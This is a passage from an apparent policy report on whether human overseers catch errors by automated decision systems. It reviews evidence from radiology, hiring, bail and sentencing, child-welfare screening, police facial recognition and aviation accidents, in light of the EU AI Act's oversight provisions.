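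Before choosing, the professionals had also stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians preferred Italians. These preferences affected their choices by about the same amount with the fair system, the generic system or no system at all. This is evidence against Gaudeul and colleagues' concern that a prejudiced reviewer could use fair advice as a neutral baseline and discriminate more precisely from there. In their summary, they write that people overrode the fair system to favour the applicants they preferred, but people favoured those applicants about as much when they had no system.

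Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for hour-long interviews and small workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They were happy to let AI analyse data, less happy to let it guide decisions, and least happy to let it judge soft qualities, so they doubted that software could grade an interview. They complained that nobody told them whether their decisions or the system's had turned out well, and they wanted guidance on when to override the system.

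Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these views are. But the complaint about feedback is important, because someone who never learns which decisions were wrong can't learn when to distrust the software. Fourteen researchers on fair AI and eight Commission policymakers discussed the findings in separate workshops, and both groups wanted regulators to look at the outcomes of decisions, not just compliance with rules.

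### Three causes of a missed error

A reviewer may miss an error because they lack a fact, misuse a fact they have, or decide the case by their own preferences. Experiments can separate these causes. Supplying a missing fact should improve decisions, but it will do little for someone who misuses the facts already on the screen. If preferences are the cause, people with different preferences will reach different decisions on the same file, whatever the software recommends. The Joint Research Centre's experiment mainly provides evidence about preferences and incentives, while earlier experiments provide more evidence about misuse.

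Ben Green, the critic of oversight policies, ran one such experiment with a colleague, Chen, in 2019. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that participants made decisions from a pretrial case file, with or without an algorithmic risk score. This comparison can show whether a score changes people's judgment. To learn whether people improve on the score, which is what matters for an oversight mandate, a researcher also has to compare them with the score used alone.

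In a 2023 experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly, shown in the middle two columns below. The last column averages the two, weighted by the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions.

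| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion from the simulated system without looking at the images would have scored 70%. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, by about one percentage point. The others scored lower because they rejected some correct suggestions and accepted most of the wrong ones.

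The radiologists had the images in front of them, so none of this was due to missing evidence. But the fall from 82.3% to 45.5% is between cases with right suggestions and cases with wrong ones, and the right suggestions probably helped. It may therefore overstate how much a wrong suggestion harms a radiologist who would otherwise have worked alone.

A newer experiment tracked where radiologists looked. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This blurs the line between missing and misused information, since an overseer may have access to all the evidence but, because of the machine's advice, never take in the part that contradicts it.

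### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of scores. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, a fairly large effect. But they did 0.23 worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

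Assessing an oversight mandate requires comparing a system with a reviewer to the same system without one. Neither of the two comparisons above quite does this, but a further breakdown comes closer. Where the AI alone outperformed people alone, adding people to the AI lowered performance by 0.54. Where people alone did better, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46. In more than 95% of these systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, much as the benefits official does.

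Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an earlier experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI alone was also right 73% of the time when identifying birds, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This is a hypothesis, but something like it must be true, because people who merely averaged their own answers with the AI's could not have beaten both.

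This result is a problem for oversight mandates because governments, as Green argues, tend to adopt software where it predicts better than their staff, and those are the conditions under which reviewers made things worse. Still, the average is a poor guide to any particular office, since results varied greatly between experiments and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only some of the variation. They tested whether results depended on who the participants were, what type of task they did and whether the AI explained its output, but not on whether the human knew something the AI didn't.

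### Reviewers who know something the software does not

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong had participants forecast demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's forecasts. The researchers suspected that people take a weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have useful information of their own.

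Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 umbrellas and the shopkeeper expects 140. The best forecast may be 140 if the shopkeeper knows about a festival that isn't in the software's data, but 100 if the shopkeeper just has a hunch. A shopkeeper who always splits the difference forecasts 120, which is 20 too low in the first case because he trusted the software too much, and 20 too high in the second because he trusted it too little.

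Participants did show this habit of averaging, which raised their prediction errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told people which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and errors fell by 25%. In a third, they steered people away from averaging, so that people would depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, and errors fell by 34%.

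The list of features is easy to provide, and it probably worked because it showed people which of the facts they knew were new to the system. A benefits official who hears from a claimant about an employer's mistake, for example, needs to know whether the software has already accounted for it. Sterz and colleagues observed that Article 14(4) mentions a system's output but not its input, and this experiment gives a practical reason to think it should mention both.

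Professional radiologists did less well with a similar advantage. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 of them assess chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with the image and an AI's probabilities of disease, with the image and the patient's clinical history, or with all three. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can resolve ambiguities in the image. For example, a cloudy patch might be pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, blood, and therefore cancer, becomes more likely.

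Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. Access to the clinical history, which the AI lacked, brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to that answer on average. Seeing the AI's probabilities did not significantly improve their estimates on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

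Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. The gains and losses in their performance cancelled out on average. They did better when the AI gave a disease a very low probability and worse when it gave an intermediate one. The AI also improved the judgments of radiologists who would have been uncertain without it, and worsened those of radiologists who would have been highly confident that a disease was absent.

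Agarwal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these patterns and found that the radiologists made two mistakes. First, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. This alone could not have made their decisions worse, because a radiologist who adjusts too little still adjusts in the right direction. Second, the radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. This is the double counting that Amin and colleagues modelled, and it can make decisions worse.

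Suppose, for example, that a disease is equally likely to be present or absent before anyone looks at the image. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 60%, and the AI also gives 60%. If the two estimates are based on separate evidence, together they justify an estimate of 69%. If both are based on the same shadow, the estimate should stay near 60%, and a radiologist who moves to 69% has counted the shadow twice.

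The radiologists made this mistake even though the researchers had told them that the AI used only the X-ray, shown them 50 examples of its output and required them to pass a comprehension test. The remedy that worked for forecasting demand was evidently not enough here. Perhaps it is easier to notice that a festival is missing from a list of inputs than to work out how far two readings of an image overlap. All the radiologists received these instructions, so the experiment can't show whether they helped a little.

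Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's output. This counts against the standard design of human oversight, which shows the reviewer the output in every case. They also find that joint readings would be best for many more patients if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. Even then, the improvement would be modest. The AI could rank a diseased case above a healthy one 85% of the time, and a perfect combination of radiologist and AI would raise this to 88%.

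*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI's recommendation, also found that they gave the AI too little weight. This is compatible with the mammography experiment, where radiologists followed wrong suggestions far too often, because a person can trust a system less than its average record deserves and still accept many of its errors. Anyone who relies sensibly on an accurate system will sometimes accept its mistakes, so counting only the accepted errors makes sensible reliance look like automation bias.

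### Explanations, confidence scores, training and time

In the meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Research on people's use of automation, summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), suggests why explanations help less than expected on average. They can make people rely on a system too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch.

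If the fraud software highlights two identical wage entries with the same date, the official can check in seconds whether someone entered the payment twice. If it displays "irregular income: high risk" instead, the official has an explanation but nothing to check. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had explanations of the second type. Plus and minus signs beside each characteristic showed them what the system preferred, but they had no way to find out whether the preference was justified.

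Confidence scores could let a reviewer accept an AI's confident outputs and concentrate on the doubtful ones. In the chest X-ray experiment, however, the uncertain predictions were the ones that made radiologists' decisions worse, even though the AI reported probabilities that showed the uncertainty. Ideally, the radiologists would have given a vague probability little weight and relied on other evidence, but they moved towards it anyway.

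Another method is to make people decide before they see the machine's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. But the reviewer then has to do the whole task, which removes much of the time saved by automation. The method also doesn't help reviewers who already give the AI too little weight, since it can make them more attached to their first opinion.

Article 14(4)(b) assumes that awareness of automation bias is useful. The experiment that comes closest to testing this warned users of the generic system that it could lead them to discriminate. The warning was true, recent and specific to the system, but they still followed the system as often as others followed the fair one. Again, there was no group without the warning, so it may have had some effect. But a general line in a manual about people's tendency to trust machines would presumably have less.

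The law doesn't address how much time reviewers should have, and these experiments are weakest on the same point. Agarwal and colleagues set no time limit. Their radiologists spent 2.79 minutes per patient on average, and the AI's predictions slowed them by about 4%. Pressure from a manager to hurry therefore can't explain their mistakes, and extra time alone might not have corrected them. A heavy caseload may still be harmful. A review of clinical software, cited in *Trusting the Tool*, found that automation bias depends partly on the effort needed to verify the advice. A hurried reviewer would cut back on that effort first.

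Reviewers face the same problems in a harder form with language models, because the output is often a fluent argument instead of a score. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that tested ways to help people judge answers from an AI that was right most of the time. In the first, people questioned the system freely, some of them after a preparatory exercise. The paper concludes that giving such judges useful help is far from simple. One obstacle, named in the title, is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an answer one already accepts. A judge who starts with a persuasive answer from the AI and looks for support will usually find some.

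*Trusting the Tool* also cites recent work in which people who received fluent help from language models felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Over several years, that would be a serious problem for oversight, which depends on the overseer's own knowledge. The work doesn't yet prove that language models cause more automation bias than older software. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible for clinicians but found no study that tested it directly.

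### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard practice. According to Lund University, the AI in the other group gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

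Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. The rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, which was its main aim, but the lower rate with AI could easily be due to chance.

These figures imply that the radiologists found roughly 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without it, but that interval cancers were only slightly fewer with AI (about 82 against 93). Some of the additional cancers may therefore have been slow-growing and would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. The AI group did have fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging because those are more dangerous.

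The trial is a useful corrective to the laboratory results because it involved real patients and a working system, but it does not contradict them. Radiologists who had AI did better than those who didn't, and the meta-analysis also found that people do better with AI than without. No group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so nobody can tell from the trial how many of the AI's errors the radiologists corrected, or how many of its correct findings they dismissed. The improvement could have come from the marks on the images, the sorting of cases, or both.

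The radiologists were also much better placed than most overseers. They had trained for years in the field, looked at the image itself, and could form an opinion without the risk score. The equivalent in the benefits office would be an official who had the original wage records and knew how to read them. The trial is good evidence for giving AI to people in that position, but it provides little evidence about an official who has only a score and a few reasons for it.

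### Real stakes and rare errors

The errors an overseer has to catch may be rare in everyday use. If the fraud software were wrong once in 1,000 cases, an official who reviewed 40 files a day would meet an error about every five weeks. Measuring the official's success rate to within about ten percentage points would require around 100 errors, and so around 100,000 files. That is far too many for a laboratory study, so experimenters raise the error rate. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong.

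Medical experiments also often use a higher rate of disease than occurs in practice. In the Swedish trial, about 7 in every 1,000 women had cancer. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used mammograms of which half showed cancer, to study how such a high rate affects radiologists' judgment.

A high error rate could distort the results in either direction. People who run into an error every few minutes have good reason to stay alert, so laboratory reviewers may catch more errors than a real overseer would after an uneventful month. But Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw ten correct suggestions and then a sudden run of errors. Someone who had used the system for a year might have known its weak spots and resisted more of the wrong suggestions.

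Long use changes reviewers' behaviour, though records alone can't show whether for better or worse. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) report in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* that when a hospital system introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs, radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or started checking less carefully.

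Low stakes are a fair objection to the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where a bad choice cost a professional a euro or two and no real applicant lost a job. The objection is weaker for the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which offering some radiologists a chance to win $120 for accuracy made no significant difference. The participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients in hospital. They are therefore unlikely to have been careless just because nobody's health depended on their answers.

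The experiments differ most from real work in how reviewers get their information. The researchers chose what each HR professional or radiologist would see, and the reviewers could not call an applicant or ask a patient another question. The professionals interviewed believed their main contribution was assessing a candidate's particular situation, and an experiment that supplies all the facts in advance cannot test whether they were right.

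## Records from systems in use

Unlike experimenters, researchers who study working offices don't control what an official knows. They can see what the official decided but often can't find out whether the decision was right.

### Why an override rate proves little

The override rate, the share of recommendations that overseers reject, is the easiest figure to get from an office's records. Suppose two benefits offices each process 1,000 fraud recommendations, and the officials in each reject 20. In the first office, the software is wrong 20 times and the officials find every error. In the second, it is wrong 200 times and the officials reject 20 files at random. On average, they catch 4 errors, overturn 16 correct recommendations and let 196 errors through. Both offices have an override rate of 2%, but only the first has effective oversight.

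A low override rate could also mean that managers dislike overrides, as some did in the Polish job centres that the EDPS described. A high rate is just as ambiguous. According to *Judging Risk*, a federal judge found that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial department's recommendations to release defendants up to 66% of the time. Those judges were not rubber-stamping the recommendations, but the federal judge found their bail decisions arbitrary in practice.

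Green notes that European data-protection regulators and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office warn in their guidance that a decision may count as solely automated if humans agree with the algorithm too often. It is reasonable to investigate frequent agreement, but a maximum agreement rate would be a bad target because an office could meet it by rejecting correct recommendations.

To assess the overseers, a researcher has to know how many of their overrides were right and how many errors they let through. Both require separate evidence of the right decision, which ordinary logs don't contain. A software fault in one American county happened to provide that evidence.

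### Allegheny County's faulty scores

Call workers on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate. Since August 2016, they have used a tool that produces a score from 1 to 20 based on public records about the family, such as past contact with child welfare and the criminal justice system. The score reflects how likely the county is to remove a child from the home or receive another report. If the removal score is 18 or higher, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", but a worker can still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

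Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data ran from January 2015 to December 2017. After they removed cases in which workers had no choice, 11,802 calls remained.

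The workers did not follow the tool blindly, since the share of calls they investigated at a given displayed score varied with whether the score was correct. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. They investigated 57% of the calls that the screen wrongly marked as mandatory to investigate, compared with 66% of all calls marked as mandatory.

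The workers were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Except in the highest range, they treated inflated scores much like correct ones. The tool's errors therefore rarely led them to miss a child at high risk, but a family with an inflated score had less protection from an unnecessary investigation.

The recalculated score is also a prediction, so a worker who agreed with it wasn't necessarily right. The social workers who visited the families provide a further check. Among investigated calls in the same 11-to-15 range, they opened a case for more than half of those with scores that were too low and for 15% of the rest. This supports the judgment of the workers who chose which calls to investigate, but it covers only the calls they selected, so it can't show how many children they missed.

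The workers evidently used the score while sometimes departing from it, although a worker who never looked at it would also appear to correct its errors. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after they got the tool, but with it they investigated 71% of the highest-risk calls, up from 58%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think a key reason for this success is that the workers still had the call itself and the county's own data system. The call gave them information the software never had. The data system gave them the records the software was supposed to read, so they could see a family's real history where the software had received a zero. Fixing the fault would remove the advantage of having the data system but not that of having the call, and the study can't show how much each contributed. It is therefore good evidence that people with access to the original records can catch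 faulty inputs, but weaker evidence that they would improve on software that works properly.

Conditions were also favourable because the workers had time to look at the records and had learned to do the job without a score. Staff hired later might not acquire the same skill. The tool didn't display its inputs or explain its scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether doing so would have helped. A list of inputs might have exposed the fault, or led workers to think they no longer needed to open the original records. The workers apparently corrected individual scores without realising that the system was malfunctioning. Under Article 14(4)(a) of the AI Act, overseers should be able to detect such malfunctions.

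De-Arteaga and colleagues add that most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and that they could analyse the fault only afterwards. But no ethics board would have let them deliberately give a hotline false scores, so this may be the best available test of how overseers handle real errors with real consequences.

### Judges who override risk scores

The best study of judges is much less favourable to overseers. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm predicted each defendant's risk of missing a court date and of being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges could reject its recommendations and did so in 18% of cases. They rejected 12% of the recommendations to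 release and 54% of those to detain, according to a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right, because someone in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new offence outside, so the court's records show outcomes only for the people the judges released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release nearly everyone within a given range of risk scores. Angelova and colleagues used those judges' results to estimate what would happen if the court released everyone in that range.

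The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same rate of release. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, for example, they compared those 80 with the 80 the algorithm rated safest. The judge looks worse only if his or her 80 miss more court dates or face more arrests than the algorithm's 80 would, so being more lenient than the algorithm's designers doesn't count against a judge.

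About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10%, or about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court manager who saw only the override rates could not have told the two groups apart.

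The difference between the good and bad judges seems to lie in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. Judges in this court usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. It listed the algorithm's inputs and scores, but also described the charges and could mention that the defendant was homeless or showed signs of mental illness. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated each group's decisions using only the first algorithm's inputs. The good judges did better than their imitation, which suggests that the extra facts helped them. The bad judges did worse than theirs, so such facts appear to have made their decisions more erratic.

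In a survey, the bad judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the good ones to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. The bad judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain unrelated defendants. A graph in the NBER summary shows their release rate falling by around 12 percentage points within two work periods, while the good judges' rate hardly changed.

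This counts against the view that overseers fail mainly because they lack evidence. Both groups had the same report, and most judges would have done better to ignore everything in it that the algorithm had not used. But the report was also a poor substitute for talking to the defendant. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. Hearings this short are normal, and *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) gives a range of two to five minutes for pretrial hearings. Short hearings can't explain why some judges did better than others under the same conditions, but the study of these judges doesn't show whether a longer conversation would have helped the rest.

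Green reads the research on American judges as showing that they often override recommendations to release, and so detain too many people. That pattern is less clear in this city. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases, so the two override rates imply that nearly half of all overrides favoured release.

### Overrides that serve a different aim

Bail judges in that city had one legal aim, to release most people while keeping missed court dates and new arrests low, so the researchers could measure accuracy by counting those events. Sentencing is different, because the law lets judges consider more than the risk of another crime. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of non-violent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) measured the score's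 effect by comparing offenders just below the cut-off for a lenient recommendation with those just above it. The two groups were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

The judges therefore paid attention to the score, but they diverted fewer than half of the people for whom it recommended an alternative to prison. Overall, the use of prison didn't fall, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to rely on the score less over time.

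Many of the judges' overrides reflected systematic leniency toward young defendants, though on these figures alone the overrides look like errors that wasted a useful tool. The score rated young defendants as high-risk because young people reoffend more often. Courts have long given young people milder sentences because they consider them less to blame. The judges had the same information about age as the software, but they took a different view of how it should affect their decisions.

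Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Compared with older defendants, those under 23 would have become 15 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, whereas the actual increase was 4 points. In the 2024 journal version, they conclude that strict obedience would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether the judges made things worse by departing from the recommendations therefore depends on how the two results are weighed. The deference models assume that the human and the machine have the same objective, so they can't describe this disagreement.

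Judges can use the same freedom for bad reasons. In the Virginia courts where the score had the most influence, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Alex Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. They themselves found no comparable gap in how Allegheny County's workers treated the tool's recommendations.

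### Agreement as protection from blame

Overseers may also agree with a machine because agreeing is safer for them. The Intercept (2020) reports that Kentucky was among the first states to require risk assessments in bail decisions. The way the state did so made it possible to test this explanation. Judges could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to demand money bail if the risk was low or moderate. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant.

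Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, finds that bail decisions without a money condition rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this rise could have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels before the new law required them to look. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, and concludes that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Even among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. Those defendants were obviously low-risk, so the judges can hardly have learned anything from the score.

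Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets judges shift some of the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state's system recommended release. The data are consistent with this but don't prove it, because judges may also have read the recommendation as an instruction from the legislature. In either case, an observer could easily mistake the rise in agreement for automation bias.

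Virginia designed its risk score for sex offenders so that it could only justify longer sentences for high-risk offenders, but average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest, as one possibility, that a low score protected judges who had wanted to be lenient but feared the political consequences if the person offended again.

Public pressure can also lead overseers to follow recommendations more often without improving their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) find that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards, and the rate of missed court dates and new arrests changed little. Holding overseers personally accountable may therefore change which decisions they are willing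 to defend without changing how well they judge.

### Facial recognition in London

In the American courts, judges departed from the machine's recommendations too readily or for their own reasons. Critics usually cite London's police for the opposite failure, accepting the machine's output too readily. Between 2016 and 2019, the Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition at ten events. Cameras scanned passers-by and raised an alert when a face resembled a photograph on a watchlist. An officer, usually in a control room, compared the two images and decided whether the match was more likely than not to be correct. If the officer decided it was, colleagues nearby tried to stop the person and check their identity.

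Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, observed the last six events and analysed 42 matches:

| Officers' decision | What happened next | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Not credible | No identity check | 16 |
| Credible | Person lost in the crowd | 4 |
| Credible | Identity check showed the match was wrong | 14 |
| Credible | Identity check confirmed the match | 8 |

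Officers judged 26 of the 42 matches correct (62%), but identity checks confirmed only 8 (19%). The claim that officers judged matches correct at three times the true rate comes from these figures. Fussey and Murray (2020) conclude in *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* that officers had a "presumption to intervene" and overwhelmingly overestimated the system's credibility.

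The comparison is inexact because nobody checked the 16 people whom officers dismissed or the four they lost. The true rate is therefore at least 19%. A fairer measure uses only the 22 people whom officers stopped. The match was right for 36% of them, which is still below the "more likely than not" standard that officers were supposed to apply.

The same figures also show that the officers may have prevented many errors. If all 16 matches they dismissed were wrong, the system made at least 30 false matches and the officers caught about half of them, though 14 people were still stopped in the street because of a wrong match. That would be poor performance for a safeguard, but better than approving every match. However, Fussey and Murray warn in discussing other trials that an officer's decision to discard a match doesn't prove the computer was wrong.

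At the first two events, officers believed all five matches they assessed, and every one was wrong. They first rejected a match at the third event. At the fourth they rejected six out of nine, but at the fifth only two out of eight. The early mistakes may have made them more careful, since an identity check told them within minutes whether they had been right. But the numbers are far too small to show a steady improvement.

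The control room had little information beyond the two photographs the software had already compared. Officers could still notice some obvious errors, such as a match between a man and a woman. But more time to look at the same images would not always have helped. In one case, an officer left the van to stop someone while colleagues were still discussing the match and beginning to doubt it because of an apparent age difference. The identity check confirmed the match.

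The identity check was far more effective because it added new evidence, usually a document or a fingerprint. It was the only step that reliably separated right matches from wrong ones. But the police had to stop the person first, so correcting the system's errors inconvenienced the people it had wrongly matched.

### What a log leaves out

The researchers in each of these studies needed something that a log of decisions would not have contained. De-Arteaga and colleagues had a fault that changed the scores but not the families being scored. Angelova and colleagues had judges who received comparable cases by chance. Albright had a date on which the advice changed but the predictions did not, and in London, officers asked people who they were.

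These accidents and rules changed what the machine displayed, which person decided, or what advice came with a prediction. None changed only the amount of evidence overseers could see or only the time they had. The studies can therefore show whether overseers corrected errors, but can only suggest why. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred the reasons for the hotline workers' success partly from conversations with county staff. Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on the judges' use of extra facts suggestive.

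A benefits office's own records may not show whether its officials judged fraud warnings correctly. If an official rejects a warning, the office may never investigate the claimant, so it won't learn whether the warning was right. If the official accepts it, a wrongly accused claimant may not appeal, and the office may not discover the mistake. The office could learn much more by investigating a random sample of accepted and rejected warnings and recording what the official had looked at before deciding.

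### What overseers say they need

Asking overseers what hinders them can reveal some reasons that logs don't record. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's remark to the *Financial Times* that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review. This is an expert's opinion and doesn't show how overseers behave when time runs short.

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops, each with three specialists in computer science or psychology. The researchers told participants that university rules required a human to check an AI system's marks. Participants had 20 minutes to check the marks for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They had a model solution and every student's answer on paper.

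Many participants tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for the kinds of answer that the system tended to mark too generously, or concentrated on borderline results, where a small error could matter most to a student. Participants felt better about these approaches, but working this way requires knowing where the system is weak, which they had to discover for themselves under time pressure.

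Participants told Faas and colleagues that it would have helped to have a clear account of their role and responsibilities, more insight into what the AI could do and how it reached its decisions, a chance to contribute something meaningful, and contact with other overseers. Articles 14 and 26 already require something like the first two, but the law includes little about the other two. An overseer who feels the work is pointless may stop looking carefully, and one who never talks to colleagues may mistake a recurring fault for a single odd case.

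The participants didn't ask for more evidence about each student, but the exercise had already given them everything they needed to mark the answers. They were also designing a screen, so they thought of things a screen could provide. A benefits official who sees only a score might first ask for the claimant's wage records and enough time to telephone the employer.

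## Accidents, court rulings and who is held responsible

Critics of oversight mandates claim that when an automated system does harm, the person closest to it gets blamed. The studies of hotline workers, judges and police officers can't test this claim because they measured people's decisions, not what happened to those people afterwards. Accidents and lawsuits provide better evidence because someone usually has to determine what the overseer knew and who should be held responsible for the harm.

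### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by crushing in a collision. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can play a similar role, absorbing the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they had limited control over. Unlike the car's crumple zone, a moral crumple zone protects the technology instead of the human.

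Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. The reactor lacked adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours. The operators had the power to intervene, but extra time was of little use while their instrument readings were misleading.

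Newspapers blamed the Three Mile Island accident on human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor except for human failures. Elish replies that managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and that designers had built a control room where operators could not see the reactor's state.

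The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had four minutes and twenty seconds before impact. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed.

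Elish accepts that these pilots had enough knowledge and time to recover, so the crash is a better example of lost skill than of an overseer without evidence. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. The crash also shows how certification rules can determine in advance who is blamed. Under the American rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then fails, only the pilot can count as having malfunctioned.

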